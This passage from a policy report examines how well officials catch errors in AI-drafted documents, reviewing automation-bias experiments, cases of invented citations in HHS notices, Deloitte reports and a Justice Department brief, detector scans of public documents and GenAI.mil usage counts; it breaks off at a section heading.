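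The expert caught the alteration by comparing the statements with other records. This method works whether a person or a model made the change, but it takes time and someone who can read accounts. A contracting officer who had only asked a model to summarise the statements would have received a summary of the altered version. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Washington Technology that detection now depends on whistleblowers or on fraud obvious enough for a person to see. She expects detection to become harder. An office can prepare by getting important records directly from the auditor or bank instead of through the company seeking the money.

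Invented citations are easier to detect, because a government lawyer can look up a decision number in a minute. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts at least 20 public decisions from 2025, in protests, appeals and related disputes, that showed signs of AI misuse. *GAO Slams Contractor For Fake Citations In Protest* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that in January 2026 GAO admonished a company for inaccurate legal citations in a protest over surgical instrument maintenance.

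References to evidence take longer to check. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA) held a seven-day hearing on a builder's claim for 182 more days and about $621,000. According to the ASBCA's *Huffman Construction LLC* (2025), the Army Corps of Engineers filed a motion five days after receiving the builder's final brief, alleging that the brief contained 29 false or misleading citations to the hearing transcript and appeared to rely on AI. The Corps's lawyers had attended the hearing and had a case to win, whereas an official who coordinates on a colleague's memo has much less reason to check every reference.

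## What experiments show about people checking machine output

The calculations for the barracks report assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in a draft. In a 2026 experiment, people who checked a language model's answers caught about 80% of the errors in one set-up and only 40% in another. Few if any published experiments have tested officials who are about to sign the document they are checking, so most of the evidence comes from online workers, students, doctors and bank staff.

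According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an action officer might keep a false contract date from a draft, or never ask about mould because the draft doesn't mention it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a strict way to measure how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. People first judge a case without advice and then see wrong advice, and the researchers count the correct judgements they abandon. Experiments on drafts can seldom do this, because reviewers have not written their own version before seeing the draft. A missed error may therefore come from haste or ignorance as well as from trust in the machine.

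### One task, three catch rates

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American online workers to judge 15 short answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of them wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Canada.

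One group could open the whole article. Another saw three paragraphs that a conventional search tool had picked, and the last saw a second model's explanation of the answer.

| Shown beside the answer | Seconds per answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 46 | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs from it | 33 | 83% | 81% | 16% |
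| A model's explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published averages. Let A be the share of judgements that were right, P the share of answers that people accepted, and c the share of wrong answers they caught. Right judgements are the correct answers people accepted plus the wrong ones they caught. Accepted answers are the same correct ones plus the wrong ones people missed. With 30% of the answers wrong, subtracting one from the other gives

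A − P = 0.3c − 0.3(1 − c), so c = (A − P + 0.3) / 0.6

In the group that saw explanations, A was 80.8% and P was 86.5%, which makes c about 40%.

The overall scores do not show this. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored about 70%, and the three groups did not differ significantly in their scores or in their confidence in their own judgements. People who read the explanations trusted the original answers more, so they had no sign that they were missing most of the errors. At a 40% catch rate, the ten-page barracks report would go out with at least one error about 76% of the time, instead of 38%.

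Participants read that the explanations came from a different AI, which would say whether it thought each answer was correct. The researchers had actually told that model to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. A model told to look for faults would probably have helped more, but an officer who asks a chatbot why its own draft mentions a contract extension is likely to get a similar justification.

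The three paragraphs worked well for simple facts, such as a location. When an answer summarised or listed several things, people with the whole article judged it more accurately than people with the explanation, and probably somewhat more accurately than people with the three paragraphs. Much of an official draft is summary. A link to one clause may be enough to check a date, but a reviewer checking a sentence about what the contract allows should have the whole contract open.

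The catch rates also come from people who looked at the material the researchers gave them, whereas an office cannot leave reviewers who don't look out of its results. Irons and colleagues excluded responses on articles where a participant had apparently not used the material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly.

### Longer texts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, used material closer to office work. In sessions of about an hour, 214 online workers in Britain and the United States each reviewed five drafts, including a tidied set of council minutes and an analysis of product reviews. GPT-4o had written a plan for each draft and then the draft itself. Three of the plans contained a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. Although participants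 could earn a bonus for good feedback, they were less likely to judge a faulty draft correctly than a sound one.

Editing a machine-written draft doesn't reliably remove its errors. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners revised machine-written descriptions of videos. The drafts helped them include obvious things they might have left out, but most editors kept some of the subtle errors, such as a description that put a circle around the wrong part of a neuron. The draft's wording also influenced what they wrote. Some editors added errors, for example by stating what a character was afraid of when the video only showed what the character did. The formula for surviving errors doesn't count errors that reviewers add, so its estimate is a little too low.

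People also miss mistakes that a system made before it wrote anything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) followed a small group supervising an AI agent as it carried out computer tasks. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong on the first task, five of ten on the second and ten of twelve on the third. The agent had assumed that the user did not live in Washington, and only two participants noticed. Many checked the final result but not the steps that led to it.

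The best result comes from medicine, where human review cut clinically significant errors in notes written by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes. But a doctor who dictated a note can check it against their memory of what it should say, which an officer who pasted in a model's draft cannot do. Editing a machine-drafted note took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations.

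Omissions were hard to spot in those notes too, and software has the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deleted passages. Litvak did not count false alarms, so some systems may have caught errors partly by flagging a lot of text. Several models together could be a useful second check on what a draft contains, but someone who knows the case still has to look for omissions.

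### How often people open the source

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they compared its answers with other material online.

People seem less careful when nobody asks them about checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), when an answer came with one citation, 24 people checked it and 72 did not. Those who checked more trusted the answers less. The experiment doesn't show whether checking made them sceptical or sceptical people check more.

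Experts admit to similar habits. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false references in research papers, surveyed 30 peer reviewers. Of these, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected that one was fake. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but reviewers have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

Effort is one reason people leave a machine's errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An office can easily create the same problem by accident, for instance if accepting a paragraph takes one click but changing it means sending the document back through coordination.

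### A survey of contracting staff

The best-known study of US defence acquisition staff measured their confidence in a machine-written text but did not test whether they could find errors in it. *Assessing DoD Confidence and Bias in AI/LLM Authored Evaluation Factors* (Hedgepeth and Tagatac, 2023), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, used the answers of 24 civilian Air Force contracting staff on a course at George Mason University. They all read the requirements for maintaining fuel systems at two bases in Spain. Then 11 received the evaluation factors from the real contract competition, and 13 received factors that ChatGPT 3.5 had written.

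The participants did not yet know who had written the text. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the human version an average of 4.45 for clarity and the AI version 2.92. Their confidence in the evaluation factors averaged 3.45 for the human version and 2.15 for the AI version. Both confidence scores were below the midpoint, although an agency had used the human version. Readers of the AI version complained that it was generic and had no clear link to the requirements. These objections are sensible and suggest that experienced staff can recognise a vague draft.

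With groups of 11 and 13, a survey has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large. These differences were statistically significant, but the survey compared one human text with one AI text, so it shows only that these readers preferred one document to the other. A different prompt or a newer model might have reversed the result. Hedgepeth and Tagatac tried Claude too late to include it, but thought it wrote much better factors.

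The researchers also surveyed 19 students and staff at their own school, but set those answers aside because they differed significantly from the first group's. If two groups of acquisition professionals can differ that much, neither can be assumed to represent the whole workforce.

In the second half of the survey, the participants were told who had written the factors, but about half were told the wrong author. Only five changed their confidence rating. Two who believed a person had written the text raised it, and three who believed it was AI lowered it. Most of that drop came from people reading the human version. None of these changes was statistically significant, but they hint that readers may mark a text down because it is labelled as AI-written, without finding anything wrong with it.

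### From online workers to people who sign

Experiments that use online workers may exaggerate automation bias, because these workers earn more per hour if they hurry and face no consequences if they miss an error. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with studies that did not. Five of those that found it had used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The evidence was much weaker in studies where specialists did tasks from their own work, and four of these found no automation bias. The comparison covers few studies, and their tasks also differed in difficulty, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

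Errors in machine output can mislead professionals too. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues published a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who saw only sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on diagnosis. Those who saw deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also indicates in its title that a tool can improve doctors' average performance and still mislead them when it is wrong.

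The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system, and were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. Discrimination is harder to notice than a wrong date because it shows up across many decisions, and each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. A reviewer who reads one letter at a time would have the same difficulty with drafts that consistently understate delays.

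*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with that stronger performer, the combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. It also did better where people alone outperformed the AI, which is a reason to give each check to someone who could have done that part of the work.

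Officials have some advantages over the people in these experiments, because they know the subject, can phone someone and have their names on the document. But they also handle many documents, and errors in their drafts are probably much rarer than the 30% in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. A reviewer who has just read 49 correct claims may not be alert to an error in the fiftieth. Like the people in the experiments, officials probably accept convincing explanations, skip checks that take effort and overlook what is missing. The percentages are probably different for officials, so an office that wants to know what share of errors its own staff catch has to measure it.

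### Remedies

The best direct evidence is for showing reviewers the source. In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, showing people selected paragraphs instead of the whole article saved 13 seconds per answer without reducing the number of errors they caught. A page number also makes checking easier. Explanations are riskier and give the reviewer more to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than working it out alone.

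Having people decide before they see the machine's advice also reduced over-reliance in earlier studies that *Trusting the Tool* cites. This is more awkward with a letter than with a diagnosis, because writing the whole reply first would defeat the purpose of using a model. Listing the required contents before opening the draft already helps guard against omissions. It might also keep much of the benefit of deciding first, but none of these experiments tested this. People may also resist it, since Ghosh and colleagues note that the measures that worked best in earlier research often annoyed their users.

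One experiment tested questions that reviewers answered after reading the draft. One version asked what the AI's plan had assumed, and another asked what would happen if a key step changed. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so staff preference is not a good basis for choosing a checking tool.

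After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with people who got no question. The adjusted figures also reverse the tasks' order of difficulty, making the faulty drafts easier to judge. Someone may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements at that stage. Until that is clear, the experiment only weakly supports adding such questions to a review form.

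General warnings probably do little, because most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, described by Hedgepeth and Tagatac, 24 students were told that an automated decision aid might be wrong, and most still relied on it without fully checking. A warning about a particular sentence may work better. Irons and colleagues cite a study in which first-person expressions of doubt in a model's output lowered people's trust in it and helped them answer more accurately. This depends on the doubt appearing in the right places, and leading models often give wrong answers with no expression of doubt.

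Some of the students in Bahner's experiment saw the aid fail in a practice session. Afterwards they checked more of its output, but not all. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to planting test errors in an office's drafts. The sample was tiny and the aid was not a language model, but the result suggests that planting errors to measure how many reviewers catch might also make them more careful. Whoever plants the errors would need to remove any that reviewers miss before the letter goes out.

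Many people support training, but there is less evidence that it works. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that intelligence analysts need to learn which questions a tool can answer, what data it was trained on and what its output represents. The essay does not test whether such lessons help analysts find errors. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

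A one-hour course on AI could do harm by making staff more trusting of its output. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off as knowledge increased. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking. Teaching staff the subject of the documents may therefore guard against uncritical checking better than teaching them about the tool, though a survey cannot prove that.

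Government rules rely on accountability more than any other remedy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different parts of their performance on a simulated flight task. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors, but accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have the same effect. An action officer is formally accountable for accuracy, but a supervisor sees a missed five-day deadline at once and may never learn of a wrong date in the document. If supervisors ask only about the deadline, the officer is in practice accountable for speed.

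### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring people to check a machine could do more harm than good if people often miss its errors. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

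Green's second point is that a promise of human oversight makes a doubtful tool look safe, so the rules let an agency adopt it without showing that it works. When something goes wrong, blame falls on the employee who was supposed to notice, even though that employee did not choose the tool and had no realistic chance of catching its errors. The Army's wording comes close to this, since it makes users solely responsible for accepting an output but gives no method for checking one.

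Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works before adopting a tool. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the tool would need democratic approval.

Green, however, wrote mainly about algorithms that guide decisions, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the right answer to such a prediction, but a reviewer can compare a contract date in a draft with the contract. The 81% catch rate and the corrected clinical notes show that people can check text well when they have the source or know the facts. These results limit Green's first point but do not refute it, because similar people caught only 40% when they read a model's explanation instead.

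Human reviewers may also serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several roles, including giving reasons for a decision and taking responsibility for it. A member of Congress who gets a wrong answer about a barracks still benefits somewhat from having a named official responsible for it, even if that official missed the mistake. Green could reply that naming an official is a poor substitute for sending a correct letter, and that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a check they had no time to do.

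Others accept that overseers are unreliable and want oversight designed to account for this. Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes principles for institutions that also monitor the overseers. Like Green, Laux wants the institution to prove that its oversight works.

Removing the duty to check would not help an office that already uses a model, because even a reviewer who catches 40% of errors leaves fewer errors than having no reviewer. Green's argument is strongest before the office adopts the tool. Before letting a model draft replies to Congress, an office could give its action officers 50 old letters with planted errors and the usual deadline, and count how many errors they catch. OMB's M-25-21 does not require agencies to test their reviewers like this, even for high-impact AI.

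## Official documents that passed review with invented sources

An office that never tests its reviewers with planted errors may learn what they miss only when someone finds a real error in a finished document. Since 2025, journalists, researchers and opposing lawyers have found several such documents, most of them with invented sources. These cases show that errors can get past review and may suggest how, but they don't show how often it happens, because nobody has counted the similar documents that were sound.

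The evidence that anyone used a model also varies. In some cases those responsible admitted it. In others people inferred it from the kind of mistake, though human authors sometimes get references wrong too.

### Seven footnotes on "body literacy"

On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. They directed applicants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and claimed that girls who learn it are "much more likely to remain abstinent". Three days later the department ended nearly all the programme's existing grants.

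Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the grant recipients and others who sued, checked the seven footnotes that supported the idea. Public Citizen (2026), the advocacy group representing the plaintiffs, used her declaration to argue in a 15 July court filing that several of the cited articles appeared not to exist.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that two of the seven articles seem to be entirely invented. Three others had real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles resembled those of articles that the same authors had published elsewhere. The real articles didn't support the department's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Talmor did not challenge the other two footnotes.

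On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions", and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not find that a particular official had used a model. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) complained that the department hardly defended the policy on its merits and promised that a later review of the record would show its reasoning. The record might also show who wrote and who cleared the footnotes, which the public accounts do not.

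*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. The footnotes were part of the reason, but Cooper also thought that HHS had imposed conditions without explaining them. The order did not restore the grants that the department had already ended, worth about $67 million, according to Common Dreams. In October, Hennepin County's lawyers alleged that the government had since awarded the money in unusual haste and out of public view (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

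By law, three-quarters of the programme's money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. In its notice, the department conceded a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. Crosscheck argues that the false footnotes appeared precisely where the law required evidence and none existed. Nobody has shown that this was deliberate, and it could easily happen by accident. A drafter who asks a model for studies supporting a claim may well get a list even if no such studies exist. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of references that support a new claim the office needs to be true.

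### The "Make America Healthy Again" report and South Africa's draft

HHS had faced similar criticism a year earlier. In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that seven of its sources did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some references appeared to be AI-generated, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now*. Some web links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations, which is stronger evidence of AI use than a wrong title. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version.

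South Africa's draft policy on AI is a less well-documented case. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) includes the country in a survey of AI fabrications that embarrassed governments. A false reference in a draft policy does less damage than one in a notice that sets the terms of a grant, because governments publish drafts partly so that outsiders can find faults in them. But somebody still approved the draft for publication, and people asked to comment on a policy should be able to trust its evidence.

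### Two reports that governments bought

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on its system for enforcing welfare payment rules, written by the consulting firm Deloitte for about US$290,000. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a researcher noticed that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used a language model from Azure OpenAI, and it had to refund part of the fee.

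The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page report on its shortage of doctors and nurses, and published it in May 2025. Six months later the Independent, a local news outlet, found made-up papers among the references. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, with six co-authors, three of whom had never worked with Tomblin Murphy. Deloitte Canada denied using AI to write the report but admitted using it for "a small number of research citations".

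Each report passed through two organisations that could have looked up its references, the firm that issued it and the government that accepted and published it. The officials may have assumed that they were paying Deloitte to do that. That assumption is reasonable, but it is not enough when someone has to answer for the published report.

Deloitte maintained both times that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true of references that the findings did not rely on. It is harder to accept in the Newfoundland and Labrador case, where the Independent found that Deloitte had drawn conclusions for cost-effectiveness analyses from made-up papers. If those conclusions are still sound, they must rest on other evidence, and readers need to know what it is.

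### A brief in defence of the Defense Department

Derence Fivehouse, a lawyer and retired Air Force colonel, sued the Defense Department because it stopped covering GLP-1 drugs for some people on a military health plan. Rudy Renfer, a lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office in North Carolina, filed a brief for the department. In December 2025 Fivehouse told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and misstated earlier rulings. Renfer replied that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*.

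FindLaw reports that some citations misrepresented real rulings, presenting narrow decisions that depended on the facts of one case as sweeping support for the government.

Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers concluded that Renfer had made "false or misleading statements" about how the errors got into the brief. The judge also summoned the office's senior leaders to explain why the whole office should not share responsibility, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026) reported. At the hearing in March 2026, Renfer gave a different account, saying he had accidentally overwritten an earlier version, panicked, had AI rewrite it, and filed the result thinking he had reviewed it. He also announced his resignation, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026).

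In its *Amended Order* (2026), the court found clear and convincing evidence that Renfer had knowingly submitted the fabricated quotations. It held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear". This case is the best documented of the group because it has both an admission and a court's finding on how the errors arose.

In November the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, released anonymized summaries of two cases. Bloomberg Law, which first reported the summaries, noted that one matches what it knew about Renfer, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026). The office concluded that the lawyer in that case broke the rules "knowingly and intentionally". It referred both cases to a unit that can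 recommend action by state bars, which license lawyers.

In the second case, which involved no invented source, a lawyer breached a protective order by uploading documents to a public AI program. The office called this reckless. Even a perfect review of the program's answer would have come too late, because the upload itself was the breach. The only useful check would have been to ask beforehand whether the program was allowed to receive the documents.

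Renfer had more reason than most officials to check his citations. He answered to the court for them, he could face professional discipline, and his opponent was a lawyer with a strong motive to look them up. Students in the flight experiment made fewer errors when they were held responsible for accuracy, but accountability did not prevent the failure here, and one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

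### The check that each office missed

| Document | What was false | Who found it | Evidence of AI use | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS funding notices | Two invented articles; three with the wrong journal | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Inferred | Find each article in the journal named, then read it |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | Papers that do not exist | Journalists | Inferred, partly from markers in links | Look up each paper |
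| Deloitte's report for Australia | Invented papers and a court quotation | A researcher | Admitted | Look up each paper; search the judgment for the quotation |
| Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador | Invented papers with real researchers' names | Journalists | Admitted for some citations | Look up each paper |
| Renfer's brief | Invented quotations; misstated rulings | The opposing party | Admitted, and confirmed by the court | Search each ruling for the quotation, then read the ruling |

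The first and easiest check on the earlier list, whether the source exists, would have caught most of these faults. At the three minutes per claim assumed for the barracks report, looking up the seven HHS references would have taken 21 minutes. If reading each of the five real articles and comparing it with the notice took 20 minutes, the whole review would have taken about two hours, for a policy that affected tens of millions of dollars in grants.

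The White House report would have taken longer to check because its initial version had 522 scientific references. Looking them all up would have taken about 26 hours, or a day for four people. Reading the papers would take weeks, so an office might reasonably read only those the main conclusions rely on.

A reviewer who searched only for the titles might have passed three of the HHS footnotes. When an article is in a different journal from the one cited, the drafter may not have read it, so the reviewer has good reason to read it.

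Outsiders found the false references in all five documents. In two cases they were opponents in a lawsuit, who had a strong reason to look. Public Citizen challenged the HHS citations 22 days after the notices came out, whereas the Canadian report had been public for six months before the Independent exposed it. False references could go unnoticed for years in a document that nobody wants to contest.

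Insiders may catch some invented sources before publication, but the drafter then deletes them and no journalist hears about it. Five failures are therefore consistent with an excellent review process that rarely fails and with a poor one that few outsiders examine. To find out which it has, an office would have to record the errors its reviewers catch as well as those they miss.

### Why the known failures are mostly invented sources

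Invented sources are unusually easy to expose. A journalist can search the journal and ask the supposed author, and readers can understand the answer without knowing medicine or law. The office that issued the document can hardly defend the reference as a matter of judgement.

The other faults leave more room for argument. A lawyer can claim that a narrow ruling supports a broad point by analogy, and a health official can claim that a study of adults has some relevance to teenagers. To prove an omission, an outsider needs to know what was in the file, and the office usually has the only copy. If the barracks letter left out the mould, the member of Congress might never learn of it unless a soldier complained.

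Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that 100 published documents contain an invented source, another 300 cite a real source that does not support the claim, and another 300 leave out something important. Outsiders prove half of the invented sources, 5% of the unsupported claims and 1% of the omissions. The public then hears of 50, 15 and 3 cases, respectively. Invented sources make up 74% of the known failures but 14% of all failures.

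An office that designed its review around the known failures would look up every reference and feel safe. Software can already do much of that checking, and models with search tools may well invent fewer sources than the models of 2025 did. But the unsupported claims and omissions would remain and would be no easier to spot.

In both the HHS and Fivehouse cases, someone checking the sources also found real ones that did not support the text. This suggests that invented sources and misused real ones occur together. A missing source is therefore a reason to check the rest of the document, not just correct the footnote.

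### Failures that stay secret

The people who exposed these documents could all read them and were free to discuss what they found. Classification prevents both. A foreign government cannot complain that a Secret assessment misquotes its newspaper, and an academic credited with an invented paper in a classified endnote will never see it. If a reviewer with clearance finds the error, the correction is normally classified too.

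The false report about a Chinese ship became public only because people spoke to CNN about the close call. Nobody would have a similar reason to talk about a wrong reference in a routine assessment. Unclassified papers that stay inside the government, such as the acquisition plan for the barracks, are nearly as hard for the public to see, although a bid protest can make some of them public.

The lack of known failures in classified documents is therefore no evidence that their reviewers do better. Inspectors with the right clearances could check this by tracing the endnotes in a sample of finished reports. They could publish the number of errors without revealing what any report was about.

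### How much public text looks machine-written

Case reports don't show how many official documents contain text from a language model. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried to estimate this in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a pilot study they presented at a workshop in July 2026. They collected 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources, some from 2021, before chatbots were common, and the rest from 2024 to April 2026.

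Atkinson and O'Bryan ran each document through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages, classifies each as human or AI-written, and reports the share it flagged as AI-written. They then averaged the shares for each source and year. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the documents and recalculating the average.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Share flagged in 2021 | Share flagged in 2026 (95% interval) |
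|---|---|---|---|
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0% | 10% (4% to 17%) |
| News from DARPA, a US defence research agency | 13 | 0% | 8% (0% to 20%) |
| US Federal Register, documents mentioning AI | 86 | 0% | 1% (0% to 3%) |
| White House science office news | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper | 100 | 0% | 14% (9% to 21%) |
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 1% | 13% (7% to 19%) |
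| China's science ministry | 42 | 0% | 11% (2% to 21%) |
| Three other sets of Chinese government documents | 184 | 0% | 0% to 1% |

By 2026, four of the ten sources had a share clearly above zero: *Military Review*, *PLA Daily*, the internet regulator and the science ministry. The two American sources closest to policymaking, the Federal Register and the White House science office, showed little or nothing. *Military Review* consists of essays giving their authors' own views, so its score is better evidence of how officers write articles than of how the Army drafts orders.

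Some of the American samples are very small. One DARPA article that the detector flagged in full would be enough to produce the 8%. The White House office had only five documents, so even if none of them contained AI text, up to 45% of the office's releases could contain it, according to the formula used earlier for trials without a failure.

The study's only check on the detector's errors is its set of 864 documents from 2021. Pangram flagged almost nothing in them, so it seldom mislabels older official prose as AI-written. This check does not show how often Pangram misses AI text, especially after a person has edited it, or rule out that people have since begun to write more like chatbots. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that detectors are fragile and that independent evidence on Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited. Pangram helped to fund the work.

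Outsiders can use the method without permission, which is its great advantage. US agencies have to publish lists of their uses of AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found errors and gaps in the lists. A monthly scan of public documents could show where to ask questions, though it would not cover internal or classified papers.

A detector also cannot show whether anyone reviewed a text, because it examines wording, which careful review may leave unchanged. If an officer checks every claim in a model's draft against the file and finds no errors, the published text still scores as AI-written. A colleague who rewrites each sentence in a personal style could bring the score down to zero without checking any claims.

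If Deloitte Canada's account is right, a detector might find little in its report, because people wrote the text and AI only helped with the references. By contrast, Pangram flagged 51% of an HHS notice from April 2026 that moved the department's chief information officer within the organisation. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn against drawing confident conclusions about single documents, and a person may have written the whole notice. Even if a model wrote half of it, the notice could be entirely correct. To find out, someone would have to compare it with the department's structure and the notice it replaced.

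## Whether review can keep up with the volume of drafts

Comparing one notice with an office's records might take an hour. Whether an agency can spare that hour for every draft depends on how many drafts its staff produce and who is left to check them. Little public data exists on either.

### What the GenAI.mil counts measure

GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months of opening, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it had 1.5 million in a talk on 12 June 2026, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). The number was almost 1.7 million by early July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*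 (2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave 1.7 million again on 22 September. Within about a day, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week.

The last two figures conflict, because a platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol may have been quoting the July total. ChatGPT and Grok had joined the platform three weeks earlier and could have brought in new people, or the weekly figure may count twice anyone who uses two of the products.

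Michael also said that the 1.5 million were using AI "every day". Mazol's September estimate of near-daily users was about half a million, so Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in. They also gave different figures for the size of the workforce. The June share is 43% of Michael's 3.5 million, and the September share is 57% of Mazol's 3 million.

The number of prompts would be a better guide to how much drafting is done than the number of users. In late June the Department of War reported "tens of millions" of prompts from more than 1.6 million people in the first six months. That is between 6 and 60 prompts per person, or one to ten a month. But a prompt may produce a ten-page report or only shorten a sentence. These counts also don't show how many documents left an office with a model's text in them, or whether anyone opened the sources. To plan its reviewing, an office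 would have to count for itself how many checkable claims its drafts contain each week.

Staff had also built 100,000 agents by April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and hundreds of thousands by late June. If an agent's instructions for answering one kind of letter point to an outdated manual, every letter it drafts can contain the same mistake.

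### Reports to Congress in five hours

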